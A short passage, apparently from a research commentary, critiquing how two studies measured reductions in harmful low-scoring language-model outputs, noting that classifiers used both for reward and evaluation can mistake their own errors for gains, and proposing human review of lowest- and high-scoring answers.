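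Chaudhary and colleagues measured success with the same classifiers that supplied the reward, so an error in a classifier would count as an improvement. Their toxicity classifier scores 0.98 out of 1 on a standard test of how well it ranks toxic comments above harmless ones. But when real failures are rare, a classifier that ranks well overall can still be wrong about most of the texts it scores lowest.

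Liu and co-authors also had another language model, Gemma 4, judge the answers. Its preferences broadly agreed with the main results, so the gains are less likely to exist only in the original scores. But the judge compared the models' answers in general, without checking whether the lowest-scored ones were harmful, and it may make some of the same mistakes as the reward model.

Neither group measured how much of the tail consists of scoring errors. Liu and co-authors suggest asking people to score several answers to each prompt and averaging the worst of those scores. It would take less work to start by having people review only the lowest-scoring answers, which would show how many are false alarms. Finding the harmful answers that the reward model missed would also require reviewing a sample of high-scoring answers, which has to be large if such failures are rare.
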